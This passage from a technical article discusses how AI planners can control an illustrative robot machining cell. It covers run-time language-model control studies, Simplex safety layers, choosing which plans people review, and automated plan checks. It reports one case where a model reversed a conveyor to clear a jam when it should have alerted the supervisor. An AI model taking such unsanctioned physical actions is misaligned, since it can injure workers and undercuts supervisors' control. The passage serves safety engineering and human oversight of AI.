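More elaborate systems that generate and verify code gave no consistent improvement. In one case, AI wrote both the program and the properties used to verify it. Both required the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go, but the receiver could only confirm this after the gripper had let go. The program therefore passed verification but never released the workpiece. Engineers should therefore write at least some of the tests themselves, or base them on a plant model that the AI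 didn't produce.

### Why one review can cover every later run

An error that engineers fix in a frozen program stays fixed, and the effort of a careful review is spread over every later run.

Suppose an engineer spends 16 hours reviewing and testing one loading program that covers every part in the illustrative cell's mix. The cell runs the program 400 times a shift, so after 250 shifts it has run 100,000 times and the engineer's time averages about 0.6 seconds per run. A run-time planner would produce 400 new plans every shift. Reviewing them all would take a person the full eight hours and allow only 72 seconds per plan, far less than the 16 hours the engineer spent on the program.

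The single review is valid only for the conditions the tests covered. If the tests used a fast gripper, they don't show what happens with a slow one. The engineer has to repeat the tests when the program, skills or equipment changes.

If engineers can list the jobs in advance, it makes sense to use AI at design time and freeze the result. Run-time planning is worth the extra oversight when they can't, for example because orders, stock and breakdowns combine in too many ways. Xia's dissertation *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* similarly recommends language models for open-ended situations and conventional PLC logic for simple, repetitive work.

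### AI that makes decisions during production

In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024) used language models to issue control commands as well as to plan. At the University of Stuttgart, they connected several language-model agents to a modular production system with conveyors and a robot arm. A manager agent turns a user's request into a plan and assigns parts of it to operator agents, each responsible for one module. Software translates sensor changes into a running log in plain language, such as a message that a carrier has reached the start of conveyor C2. The operator agent reads the log and its standard operating procedure, then produces a short reason and a command, such as running the conveyor forward for 13 seconds.

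The researchers compared the agents' commands with reference answers in 100 test cases. With GPT-4o, 81% matched. The model was right in all the routine cases, which the operating procedure covered, but in only 41% of the unexpected ones. Conventional logic could also have handled the routine cases, so the main reason for using the model was the unexpected cases, where it performed worst.

The model's written reasons would have been a poor guide for a reviewer. In the unexpected cases, human raters gave them an average of 4.0 out of 5 for plausibility, even though most of the commands didn't match the reference. In one example from Xia's dissertation, a conveyor failed to move forward. The correct response was to alert the supervisor, but the model reversed the conveyor for two seconds to clear a possible jam. This might have worked, but it could also have injured someone who had reached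 in to free the workpiece.

After further training on the test dataset, GPT-4o matched all 100 references. This result shows that the model could learn those cases, but not how it would respond to new ones. Xia and colleagues considered anything below 100% too unreliable for direct control and suggested that such a system propose actions for a supervisor to approve. According to the dissertation, people monitored the production experiments continuously.

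A validation loop can catch some errors before a command reaches the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, describe one with five parts:

1. A monitoring agent watches the sensors and starts the loop when a reading leaves its permitted range.
2. An action agent proposes a response.
3. A digital twin simulates the response.
4. A validation agent compares the simulated result with the plant's limits.
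5. If the result breaks a limit, a reprompting agent explains the problem to the action agent, which tries again.

If no proposal passes within a set number of attempts, the design calls for handing control to a cautious fallback or a human operator.

Vyas and Mercangöz first tested the loop on abstract recovery problems, in which the model had to find a route from a fault to normal operation through up to 25 states, using only permitted moves. GPT-4o's first route was valid in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on problem size, and it always found a valid route within five retries. A much smaller Llama model succeeded on only 30% of the largest problems. It often repeated a route that the loop had already rejected, despite instructions to avoid it. The test shows that the loop can correct a model, but it gives no reason to use a model for the search, since a conventional search algorithm solves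 this kind of problem every time.

In the second test, the model set the power of two small heaters to hold an average temperature while a fan cooled one of them. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5's average error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a conventional feedback controller. The gap was wider in simulation, where the errors were 0.62 and 0.21 degrees. Some of the model's calculations ignored heat loss, and in one example it gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter.

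The physical test also exposed a timing problem. The loop took 34 seconds on average, and up to 73, to reach a decision, while the heaters kept running on the previous command. By then, the temperatures the model had started from were out of date. A 34-second delay might be acceptable between loading jobs in the illustrative cell, but it is too long for steering a moving arm.

Neither test tried handing over to a fallback or a person. When the retries ran out, the first test used the last proposed route and the second applied the best available action. In a robot cell, this would mean running a plan that had failed validation. The integrator should instead program the cell to hold the arm in a safe position and call the operator.

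The models in both studies are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer errors. Even with a better model, it is still necessary to decide what happens when validation fails and to confirm that the plant hasn't changed while the model was working.

### Leaving the schedule to a conventional solver

An integrator can also reduce what reviewers have to check by giving the AI planner a smaller job. In Su and colleagues' system, the language model only lists the operations, assigns each one to a robot and puts the operations on each workpiece in order, while a conventional solver handles conflicts over shared machines.

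The solver works on a graph in which each operation is a point and arrows show the required order for each workpiece. An undirected line connects any two operations that need the same robot or machine. The solver gives every line a direction to set which operation goes first, and avoids loops in which operations would wait for each other forever. For example, if arms A and B both have a blank for machine 1, a line connects the two loading operations. If the solver points the line from A to B, B waits until A has finished.

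When the model itself worked out all the dependencies between operations, success on complex tasks fell from 68% to 36%, and the best competing method reached 24%. Su and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to the steps still left to the model, which sometimes divided the task incorrectly or assigned an operation to a robot that couldn't reach the workpiece. A reviewer can concentrate on those choices and spend less time on the schedule.

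The researchers also tried the system on three real arms that placed workpieces on conveyors. An expert spent about 15 minutes describing the scene, and the team checked the plan and code in simulation before running them. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't establish how often the method works outside simulation.

A solver can only avoid conflicts that appear in the description it receives. If the model omits the fact that an operation needs machine 1, the graph has no line for that conflict and the solver may send both arms in at once. The PLC therefore still needs an interlock that admits one arm at a time.

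### Keeping a fixed safety layer below the planner

The interlock helps only if the planner cannot bypass it. The planner should be able to request skills and supply their parameters, but not send commands directly to the motors or change a speed limit. The PLC then applies its interlocks to each request, and the safety functions can stop the arm whatever the PLC or the planner does.

Separation also matters inside the computer. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran AI and safety software on the same chip but in two isolated environments. The AI ran on an ordinary operating system, which they treated as untrustworthy, while the safety software had sole control of the sensors and motors. The safety software should therefore keep working if the AI side crashes, is delayed or suffers a cyberattack. They tested the arrangement on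 a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled robot.

Their design follows the Simplex architecture, a general way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. An untrusted controller normally runs the system, a simple trusted controller serves as a fallback, and a monitor switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) traces the architecture to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and describes it as combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

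Engineers first determine every state from which the fallback can still bring the machine to safety. While the machine runs, the monitor repeatedly checks whether the machine will still be in one of those states at the next check. If so, the untrusted controller continues. If not, the fallback takes over immediately, because waiting until the machine was in danger would be too late.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. A robot arm's fallback may only need to brake. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to arms that work near people. Its system allows a short movement only after verifying that the arm could safely make it and then brake to a standstill. If verification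 fails, the arm follows the last braking path that passed, so an arm that starts from a safe standstill always has a verified way to stop.

In the illustrative cell, suppose that a flawed plan sends arm A towards machine 1 while the door is closed. The arm moves at its maximum speed of 1 metre per second. The monitor checks its position every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to respond. They then slow the arm at 2.5 metres per second squared. If v is the speed, t₁ the time between checks, t₂ the brake delay and a the deceleration, the arm may continue only if its distance d from the door satisfies:

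d > v(t₁ + t₂) + v²/(2a) = 1 × (0.1 + 0.1) + 1²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.4 metres

When the arm is 0.45 metres from the door, the monitor lets it continue. At the next check the arm is 0.35 metres away, so the monitor switches to the fallback. The arm travels 0.1 metres before the brakes respond and 0.2 metres while braking, and stops 0.05 metres from the door. If the monitor had switched one check later, the arm would have been 0.25 metres away and needed 0.3 metres to stop.

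The rule restricts the planner more when engineers know less about the fallback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that Simplex can allow only as much freedom as the certified safe region permits. If the engineers could guarantee a deceleration of only 1 metre per second squared, perhaps because some blanks are heavy, the limit would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 metres. The monitor would then interrupt some safe movements.

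Braking is also a suitable fallback only where the arm can safely stand still. A closing door could hit an arm that has stopped in the doorway, so the PLC must keep the door from closing while the arm is there. The integrator must also decide when the monitor should return control to the plan. If it did so as soon as the arm stopped, the unchanged plan would send the arm forward again. In this cell, the arm should wait until the door sensor reads "open", and the operator should find out why the plan sent it there early.

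### Plans that are safe but wrong

Simplex protects only what engineers include in the definition of a safe state. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) demonstrated this by inserting faults into high-level commands in a driving simulator. The faults could make the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or take a route it couldn't finish within its budget, without necessarily causing a collision.

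A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the commands that would ruin the mission. The car completed 44% of its missions, the same share as without any monitor. Tsai and Hariri then added a check that predicted whether the car could still complete the mission after each command, and the completion rate rose to 73%. They tested each method in 108 runs.

Loading a blank of the wrong alloy is the same kind of error, because the door, vise and arm stay in permitted states throughout, so a faster monitor or better brakes would not prevent it.

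The integrator can add a rule that compares each blank with the production order, and automated plan checks can apply it before a person sees the plan. The rule works only if the cell's records are correct. If someone has put the wrong alloy in position 14 of the tray, a plan to pick blank 14 still matches the order. Catching that error takes a sensor that can identify the material or a person who notices.

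### Whether AI belongs in safety functions

The main argument for keeping AI out of safety functions is that it is hard to prove that a learned model fails rarely enough. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a conventional safety function from its components and structure, but for a learned model they depend much more on testing. If a system runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its dangerous failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. Performance level d requires a rate below one per million hours, so showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That is about 340 years of continuous operation for one cell, or 3.4 years for 100 cells. A new version of the model could require the test to start again.

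The case for AI-based sensing is that conventional safeguards detect very little about the people they protect. A light curtain stops the arm when anything crosses it, whether a hand or a piece of cardboard. Safety methods that don't measure a person's position have to assume the worst and keep the arm slow. Thumm and colleagues report that earlier systems with continuous position measurements could keep an arm working while someone was about 0.2 metres away. Better sensing could therefore let people and robots share a space without a fence, perhaps without losing much speed.

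Thumm and colleagues' safety proof assumes that the measurement error and delay have known maximums. They used a motion-tracking system in their experiments. A camera with a learned model might locate people more accurately on average but still occasionally miss someone altogether, which would leave no maximum error to use in the proof. The lack of such a maximum is the main obstacle to AI-based sensing.

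Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies Simplex to perception, so that a machine-learning component and a safety layer interpret the surroundings together. Using different sensors or algorithms for each makes one fault less likely to affect both. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) uses the language model only at design time, to help engineers turn a standard's text into precise requirements, such as a maximum speed or braking distance. Deterministic software makes the safety decisions while the robot runs.

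With current evidence, the most defensible use of AI-based sensing at run time is to let it slow or stop the arm but never cancel a stop or raise a speed limit. If the AI misses a person, the conventional safeguard still works. If it detects a person who isn't there, the factory loses some production. This restriction gives up much of the benefit, because running faster near people requires the AI to relax a limit. A factory that is content to keep the fence around the illustrative cell has little reason to take the risk of letting the AI do that.

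## Choosing which plans a person must review

One person can't review every plan in the illustrative cell. A new plan arrives every 72 seconds and takes 90 seconds to read, so reviewing all 400 plans from an eight-hour shift would take 10 hours. A queue builds up from the start. By the end of the shift 80 plans are waiting, and the newest will wait another two hours.

If the cell refers only 40 plans for review, reading them takes one hour, but the other 360 run unread. How well this protects the factory depends on which 40 the cell refers. A random 40 would include, on average, 0.8 of the shift's 8 flawed plans, so about seven flawed plans would run unread. A useful selection rule has to catch many more flawed plans than random selection would.

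### Where a review can take place

Engineers can start by testing each skill in the skill library, such as placing a blank in a vise, and approving it together with the range its parameters may take. This catches a gripper that squeezes too hard or an approach path that clips the vise, and the correction benefits every plan that uses the skill. The work takes hours per skill, and more whenever the tool changes. Testing skills can't catch a plan that applies sound skills to the wrong part.

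An engineer can also approve a class of plans, such as "either arm loads a blank listed in the current order into an empty machine, using the standard five steps". Software checks each new plan against the definition, and a person reviews only the plans that don't fit. One careful review then covers thousands of runs, much as it does for a frozen program. The class is hard to define well, because a broad definition admits plans that nobody imagined and a narrow one sends most plans back to the reviewer.

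A reviewer who approves each plan can catch a wrong part, order or destination, though reviewers miss some errors even in plans they read. Reading each plan takes time, and the arm may lose production while it waits.

Another option is for a reviewer to approve individual risky steps. The arm carries out the plan until it reaches a marked step, such as the start of cutting, then waits for approval. The reviewer sees the current state of the cell, which may differ from what the planner predicted. However, a reviewer who sees only one step can't easily tell whether an earlier step left something undone.

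Finally, a person may handle only the cases the robot refers to them. This takes the least time, but it catches only problems the planner or a monitor detects. If the planner chooses the wrong blank with high confidence, the plan runs without human review.

### Levels of automation

Human factors researchers have long graded how much a machine does before it involves a person. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, developed the scale into a general model. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. Levels 5 and 6 matter most for plan review. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person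 approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time.

If a plan arrives while the reviewer is busy clearing a jam, a level 5 cell waits for approval, while a level 6 cell runs the plan. The illustrative cell could get through all 400 plans at level 6, but only because no response would count as approval. Level 6 is therefore reasonable only for plans the factory would accept running unread.

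Parasuraman and colleagues also separate four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A robot cell could read the tray and move the arm automatically but still need a person to approve the choice of blank. They say designers should set the degree for each function by considering first its effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its actions.

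Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | Equivalent in a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A person writes the plan and asks the AI for help with parts of it |
| 2 | Collaborator | A person and the AI planner both write and edit the plan |
| 3 | Consultant | The planner writes the plan, and a person comments or requests changes |
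| 4 | Approver | The plan runs, and a person deals with blocked or specified risky steps |
| 5 | Observer | A person can watch and switch the cell off |

The labels can be misleading. At level 4, where the person is called an approver, the agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments, so someone who reads every plan before it runs is closer to a consultant than to an approver.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A factory can therefore install a better planner and still require the same approvals. They also warn that at level 4, users may approve requests without thinking, and an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. The second problem is easier to solve in a robot cell than on an office computer, because the cell has a short list of skills and engineers can mark the risky ones in advance.

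### Criteria for choosing

Severity means the harm a flawed plan could still do with the fixed safety layer in place. In the illustrative cell, that harm ranges from a few wasted seconds to a broken spindle or a customer receiving a part made from the wrong alloy. Reversibility often changes partway through a plan. An operator can remove the wrong blank from the vise until the machine starts cutting, so the last useful moment for review is just before the cut.

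A novel plan is more likely to have a flaw, so the first plan for a new part needs more attention than one that repeats a combination of part, machine and steps that has worked hundreds of times.

These criteria can be combined in a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the plan is flawed, c the chance that the reviewer catches the flaw, L the loss it would cause and R the cost of the review, including the robot's waiting time. Review is worthwhile if:

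p × c × L > R

Suppose a review costs €2 and the reviewer catches half the flaws. If 2% of plans are flawed, review saves money when a flaw would cost more than €200. If 10% of the plans for new parts are flawed, the threshold for those plans falls to €40. The calculation doesn't apply to injuries, which the fixed safety layer has to prevent.

The other two criteria determine whether a person can help at all. One is the time available. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) describes a system for changing the work of four simulated robot lines that sort surgical instruments. A language model proposes strategies, a digital twin tests them, and the operator accepts, revises or cancels the recommended one. After a request, the system took an average of 608 seconds to produce all the records needed to judge the case, not including the time a person would need to study the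 result. A ten-minute wait is acceptable for approving a new class of plans, but too long for a plan that must start within 72 seconds.

The reviewer must also have the information needed to spot an error. In one of Ko and Lin's tests, the request was to give priority to instruments other than scissors. The system turned this into "first come, first served" and simulated the wrong strategy. A reviewer who saw only the simulation results could have approved it, because the error was in the translation of the request. Two alloys can look identical on camera, so asking a remote reviewer to confirm the alloy from an image would add delay without adding information. The factory should use a material test instead.

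### How a planner can decide when to ask

Language models can express high confidence in wrong answers, so a rule such as "ask if confidence is below 80%" is unreliable by itself. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that sets the threshold statistically. It uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one.

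Before deployment, people label the correct next step in a calibration set of example situations. For each example, the language model lists four candidate steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability. The error score for the example is 1 minus the probability of the correct option, so a high score means the model gave the correct option a low probability.

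Suppose the illustrative cell has N = 400 labelled examples and the factory accepts an error rate of ε = 0.05. The system sorts the error scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position:

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈401 × 0.95⌉ = 381

If that score is 0.88, the planner must keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. Suppose an operator asks for "the next steel blank" when the tray holds two grades of steel. The model gives blank 14 a probability of 0.62, blank 15 a probability of 0.25, and each of the other three options at most 0.06. The planner keeps both blanks, so the robot asks which one the operator means. If blank 14 had been given a probability of 0.93, it would have been the only option left, and the robot would have picked it up without asking.

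The guarantee assumes that the new situation comes from the same mix as the 400 examples. Its error score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 401 scores. The probability that it is among the lowest 381 is therefore at least 381/401, just over 95%, in which case the correct option stays in the set. For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

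The 95% is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks, so the error rate among plans that run without review could be higher than 5%. The illustrative planner already gets 98% of its plans right, so a 95% guarantee would be below its current accuracy. Setting ε to 0.01 would limit the average to 4 wrong plans a shift. Ren and colleagues use a stricter formula to be 99% confident that the guarantee holds for a particular calibration set. With 400 examples, the highest guarantee this formula can give is 98.9%, and reaching 99% takes at least 459 examples. Labelling 400 examples took them 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and about 4 hours for multi-step ones.

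In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, but the model had been told only some of them. The target success rate was 75%. Over 50 trials, the arm completed 74% of the tasks with help and 38% without it. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. If the illustrative cell asked for help with 92% of its plans, it would refer 368 of 400. The experiment used deliberately ambiguous tasks and a 2023 model, so a current planner with clear production orders should ask much less often.

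The guarantee still holds with a weaker model, but the system asks for help more often. In tests based on kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 tended to pick certain answer letters regardless of what they stood for. The method still met its planning target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the main model.

### Why a factory change can break the guarantee

Ren and colleagues' guarantee holds only if situations in production resemble those in the calibration set, the person answers correctly, the text given to the model fully describes the relevant objects, and the robot can carry out the step it chooses.

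A factory can break the first assumption without changing the planner. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changed surroundings, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons why conformal guarantees don't strictly hold in deployment. Suppose a new supplier's labels lead the planner to confuse two alloys. The planner may give the wrong blank a probability of 0.95, and that choice will pass the old threshold. The method gives no warning, because the number of questions may stay the same or even fall. The factory should therefore recalibrate after a change of parts, sensors, planner or instructions, and go back to reading more plans until it has.

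The third assumption fails whenever the cell's records are wrong, because the planner then has no reason to ask.

### What newer methods add

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. Their system samples ten possible movements, predicts each outcome and describes it in words. A model then compares these descriptions with the instruction to narrow down the options, which include "none of the above". If one movement remains, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm. In a factory, these requests could go to different people, because an operator can say which blank is needed but may not be able to correct a failing grasp.

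When a real robot arm picked up a cup, people intervened during 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement between several models triggered a request for help. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step, however long the answer took, so these figures may understate the interruption.

A vision-language-action model may offer no readable options to choose from. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a component to predict how far the model's next movement will differ from an expert's. The method tests different thresholds for asking the expert for help on complete tasks, rejects any that don't clearly meet the target failure rate, and chooses the remaining threshold that triggers requests least often. This met the target in 11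 of 12 simulated settings, but the targets were success rates of only 35% to 80%, and the three models asked for help at 21% to 49% of decision points on average. The expert was another trained model, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with that many requests.

Liu and colleagues show that it matters when the system asks an expert for help. With one of the models, asking at 49% of decision points raised success from 62.8% to 72.0%, while asking equally often at random moments raised it only to 65.5%. The system also stored the expert's corrections and needed less help over time, but each addition to its memory changed its behaviour, so the researchers recalibrated it every time with fresh tasks.

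Other work starts from the limited number of questions that people can answer. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), a simulated robot had a fixed limit on the questions it could ask to confirm which object an instruction referred to. Two new variants of conformal prediction identified objects more accurately than KnowNo at every limit. A factory could similarly set a limit of, for example, 40 questions a shift, but it could then lower the error rate only by improving the planner or the selection method.

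### Remote staff who handle exceptions

Warehouses already use review by referral on a commercial scale. Plus One Robotics, a US company, supplies vision software for robots that pick parcels and other goods. According to Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*, it also employs remote supervisors, called crew chiefs, who step in around the clock when a robot needs help. The company's paper *Human Centered Pick And Place Automation* explains that the crew chief looks at the same image as the robot and clicks on the item to pick. Each crew chief supervises "10 or more" robots, according to Plus One Robotics' *Full Circle, from Order-Filling to Filling POs*.

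That ratio is a vendor's figure and depends on how long each request takes. If a click takes 10 seconds, one person can answer at most 360 requests an hour, or 36 for each of ten robots. At 1.5 minutes per request, the limit is 4 an hour per robot. Reviewing the 40 referrals from the illustrative cell's two arms takes 7.5 minutes an hour. At that rate, one person would spend 37.5 minutes of every hour reviewing plans for ten arms and could not keep up with 20.

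Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, describes pavement robots in Seoul, a very different setting from a factory. Remote workers each watch 20 or more robots and steer them through crossings and jams. On a one-kilometre trip, the remaining 0.8% is 8 metres, roughly the width of a small street, so a robot could need help on every trip and still achieve the 99.2%. A factory should count referrals per 100 plans and the minutes each one takes, because the share of work done without help is a poor guide to staffing.

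### A decision table for the illustrative cell

The cell can combine several review points. In this table, each plan counts once, under the strictest rule that applies to it. The numbers are invented to match the 40 referrals.

| Situation | Plans per shift | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or changed skill | None until approved | An engineer tests and approves the skill | One error could affect every plan |
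| Approved class, familiar part, one option left | 360 | The plan runs unread | Low novelty; a mistake usually costs one blank |
| First plans for a new part or machine setting | 10 | A person reads the whole plan before the arm moves | High novelty |
| More than one option left | 22 | A person chooses between them | The instruction or the scene is ambiguous |
| Expensive blank | 8 | A person confirms the part and cutting program just before the cut | The cut is irreversible |
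| Alloy not confirmed by the records | None until confirmed | The cell holds the blank for a material test | A reviewer can't see the difference |

If nobody answers a referral, the cell should wait or move on to another job it can do safely. Five referrals an hour keep the reviewer busy for an eighth of the time. If they arrive at random, about one in eight will come while the reviewer is handling another, so the arm will occasionally wait longer than 1.5 minutes.

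The table doesn't show how many flawed plans are among the 360. To find out, the factory can have someone read ten of them each shift, chosen at random, after they have run, which takes another 15 minutes. If the referrals include 5 of the 8 flawed plans, the other 3 are among the 360, and the reader will find fewer than two flawed plans on average in 20 shifts. The factory will therefore need months of checks before it can safely widen the approved class, but a single serious flaw is reason enough to narrow it at once.

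## Checking a plan by machine before a person sees it

Software can check all 400 plans in a shift, including the 360 that no person reads before they run. Each check compares a plan with something engineers have described in advance, such as the permitted skills, the rules of the cell or the shape of the machines. If a plan fails, the software returns it to the AI planner with the reason, and the planner tries again. The software runs the quickest checks first so that it doesn't spend time simulating a plan with an obvious error.

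Suppose the illustrative cell receives an order for a new part, a steel bracket. The planner's first draft has seven steps:

1. Arm A picks blank 14 from the tray.
2. The cell waits until door 1 is open.
3. Arm A places the blank in vise 1, entering 20 mm above the jaws at 1 metre per second.
4. Vise 1 closes with a force of 40 kilonewtons.
5. Arm A lets go and withdraws.
6. Machine 1 starts cutting program 208.
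7. Door 1 closes.

This draft contains six errors. Software can find five of them.

### Valid format and permitted skills

The first check confirms that every step calls a skill in the library and supplies the parameters that skill needs. Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, describe a version of this check for a robot arm that pours and moves food. The software checks that each call has the required fields and data types, that values such as the tilt angle are within their limits, and that the cameras have found the named object. A call that fails does not reach the motion-planning software.

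Step 4 of the bracket plan fails the check because its force exceeds the 20 kilonewtons that engineers approved for the vise skill. The planner then lowers the force to 15 kilonewtons.

If the planner writes code, a complete program can still contain commands that don't exist. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation*, a language model without access to manuals wrote five complete programs in ABB's RAPID language, but only one passed a content check. Typical errors included invented instructions such as "DInput", which look plausible to anyone who doesn't know RAPID.

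A format check can't detect a correctly formatted call made at the wrong moment or on the wrong object. When Hong and colleagues let the language model choose the order of steps but kept all their other checks, average success on four pouring tasks fell from 72.5% to 47.5%. They ran only ten trials per task, but the drop is large enough to suggest that step order needs its own check.

### Preconditions and effects

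A precondition is something that must be true before a skill starts, and an effect is something the skill changes. Engineers write both down for every skill. The software starts from the recorded state of the cell and steps through the plan without running it, checking each step's preconditions and then applying its effects to the simulated state.

After step 5 of the bracket plan, the blank is in vise 1, the vise is closed, arm A is outside and door 1 is still open. Step 6 starts the cutting program, which requires the door to be closed. The check therefore fails at step 6, and the planner swaps steps 6 and 7.

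*LOGIV* (2026) uses an existing program called VAL to validate plans. VAL checks whether each step acts on suitable objects, whether the step's preconditions hold, and whether the final state meets the goal. If a check fails, VAL reports where and why. The goal check catches plans whose steps are all valid but that end before reaching the goal.

The main advantage of such a validator is that its guarantee doesn't depend on the planner. In the block-stacking example in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), the validator approves only plans that follow the rules and reach the goal, so the robot never runs an invalid plan, however many GPT-4 proposes.

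However, a plan is "valid" only according to the description. If engineers forget to write that someone must clear metal chips from the vise before the next blank goes in, a plan that skips this step will pass. The check also depends on the cell's records being correct, as does the comparison of blanks with the production order.

Having a language model write the descriptions adds another risk, because the model may change their meaning. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of safety checks for language-model agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into a standard planning language kept their meaning. If a wrong translation is still correctly formed, the check runs normally and gives false assurance. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their main findings as very low, so the exact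 percentages may not hold elsewhere. For a robot cell with a few dozen skills, an engineer can avoid the problem by writing the descriptions by hand.

### Ordering rules in temporal logic

Some rules apply to a whole sequence or to two arms at once, so they don't fit into the preconditions of a single skill. Engineers can express them in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. For a cell in which the arm can reach over a walkway, "never open the gripper above the walkway" becomes:

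G ¬(gripper_opens ∧ above_walkway)

G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". The rule ¬cutting_starts U door_closed forbids cutting from starting until the door has closed. A plan in which the door never closes also breaks the rule.

In *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026) used such rules to check plans GPT-5 wrote for several robots assembling parts. Their software turns each rule into a small state machine with a "violated" state. It then searches every order in which the robots' actions could happen. If any order leads to the violated state, the software sends the planner the broken rule and the events that led there.

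This search finds conflicts that appear only when two plans run together. For example, arm B is due to remove a finished part from machine 1 while arm A is loading the bracket. Each plan passes by itself, but if arm B is slow, both arms could be inside the machine at once, which would break the rule G ¬(A_in_machine_1 ∧ B_in_machine_1). The planner therefore changes step 2 so that arm A also waits until arm B is out. The PLC's interlock would have kept arm A out anyway, but a planner that relied on it could leave the two arms waiting for each other.

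Lim and colleagues ran 20 trials in each of three scenarios. In the comparison condition, GPT-5 received the same rules in plain language, without any check.

| Robots, parts and rules | Rules satisfied without the check | Rules satisfied with the check and up to five repairs | Average checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 0.1 seconds |
| 3, 4 and 3 | 76% | 92% | 1.5 seconds |
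| 4, 6 and 4 | 50% | 86% | 25 seconds |

The figures stay below 100% because GPT-5 sometimes failed to repair a plan, so a cell must reject any plan that still breaks a rule after the last attempt. Checking time grew quickly because the number of combined states the software had to search rose from 170 in the smallest scenario to 14,618 in the largest. The illustrative cell is closest to the smallest scenario, so the delay would hardly matter there.

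Temporal logic can't catch violations of a rule that is missing or written incorrectly. Lim and colleagues had a language model translate the rules, and their method requires an expert to validate each one. Engineers can also test the rules on plans with known faults. The validation of *PLCWorld*, for example, included 542 deliberately faulty control programs, each meant to trigger a particular rule. Every program triggered its rule under at least one test condition. The researchers also ran correct programs to check that the rules didn't reject them.

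### Reachability and collisions in simulation

The checks so far treat "place the blank in vise 1" as a single event. A simulation computes the arm's actual path and tests whether the arm can reach the target and whether anything is in the way. In step 3 of the bracket plan, the gripper enters with its fingertips 20 mm above the jaws, but the blank hangs 35 mm below the fingertips and would strike the vise. The planner raises the entry height to 60 mm, which leaves 25 mm between the blank and the jaws.

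*Retrieval-grounded robot program generation* reports a similar error. A program for moving 100 mm tall boxes with a suction cup then had to handle 200 mm boxes, but it still used the old release height. This put the cup 60 mm below the top of the taller box, and the box didn't come free. The program had a valid structure and all its targets were within reach. A code review caught only part of the problem because it didn't model suction. The simulation exposed the error because the software checked whether the box had stayed on the pallet after release.

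In another job in the same study, the robot had to stack 14 boxes. The first two attempts failed because some targets were out of reach. The third placed six boxes before a wrist joint exceeded its range. A simulation of a single pick and place would have missed that failure, so engineers should simulate the complete job.

No simulation can detect a difference between its model and the real cell. Hong and colleagues tested a robot that moved fruit to a bowl, and one of ten trials ended in a collision even though the motion had passed the collision check. The system had misjudged the position of an object near the edge of the camera's view. In the illustrative cell, a spanner left in machine 1 could also cause a collision that the check misses.

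### Speed, pinch points and tool direction

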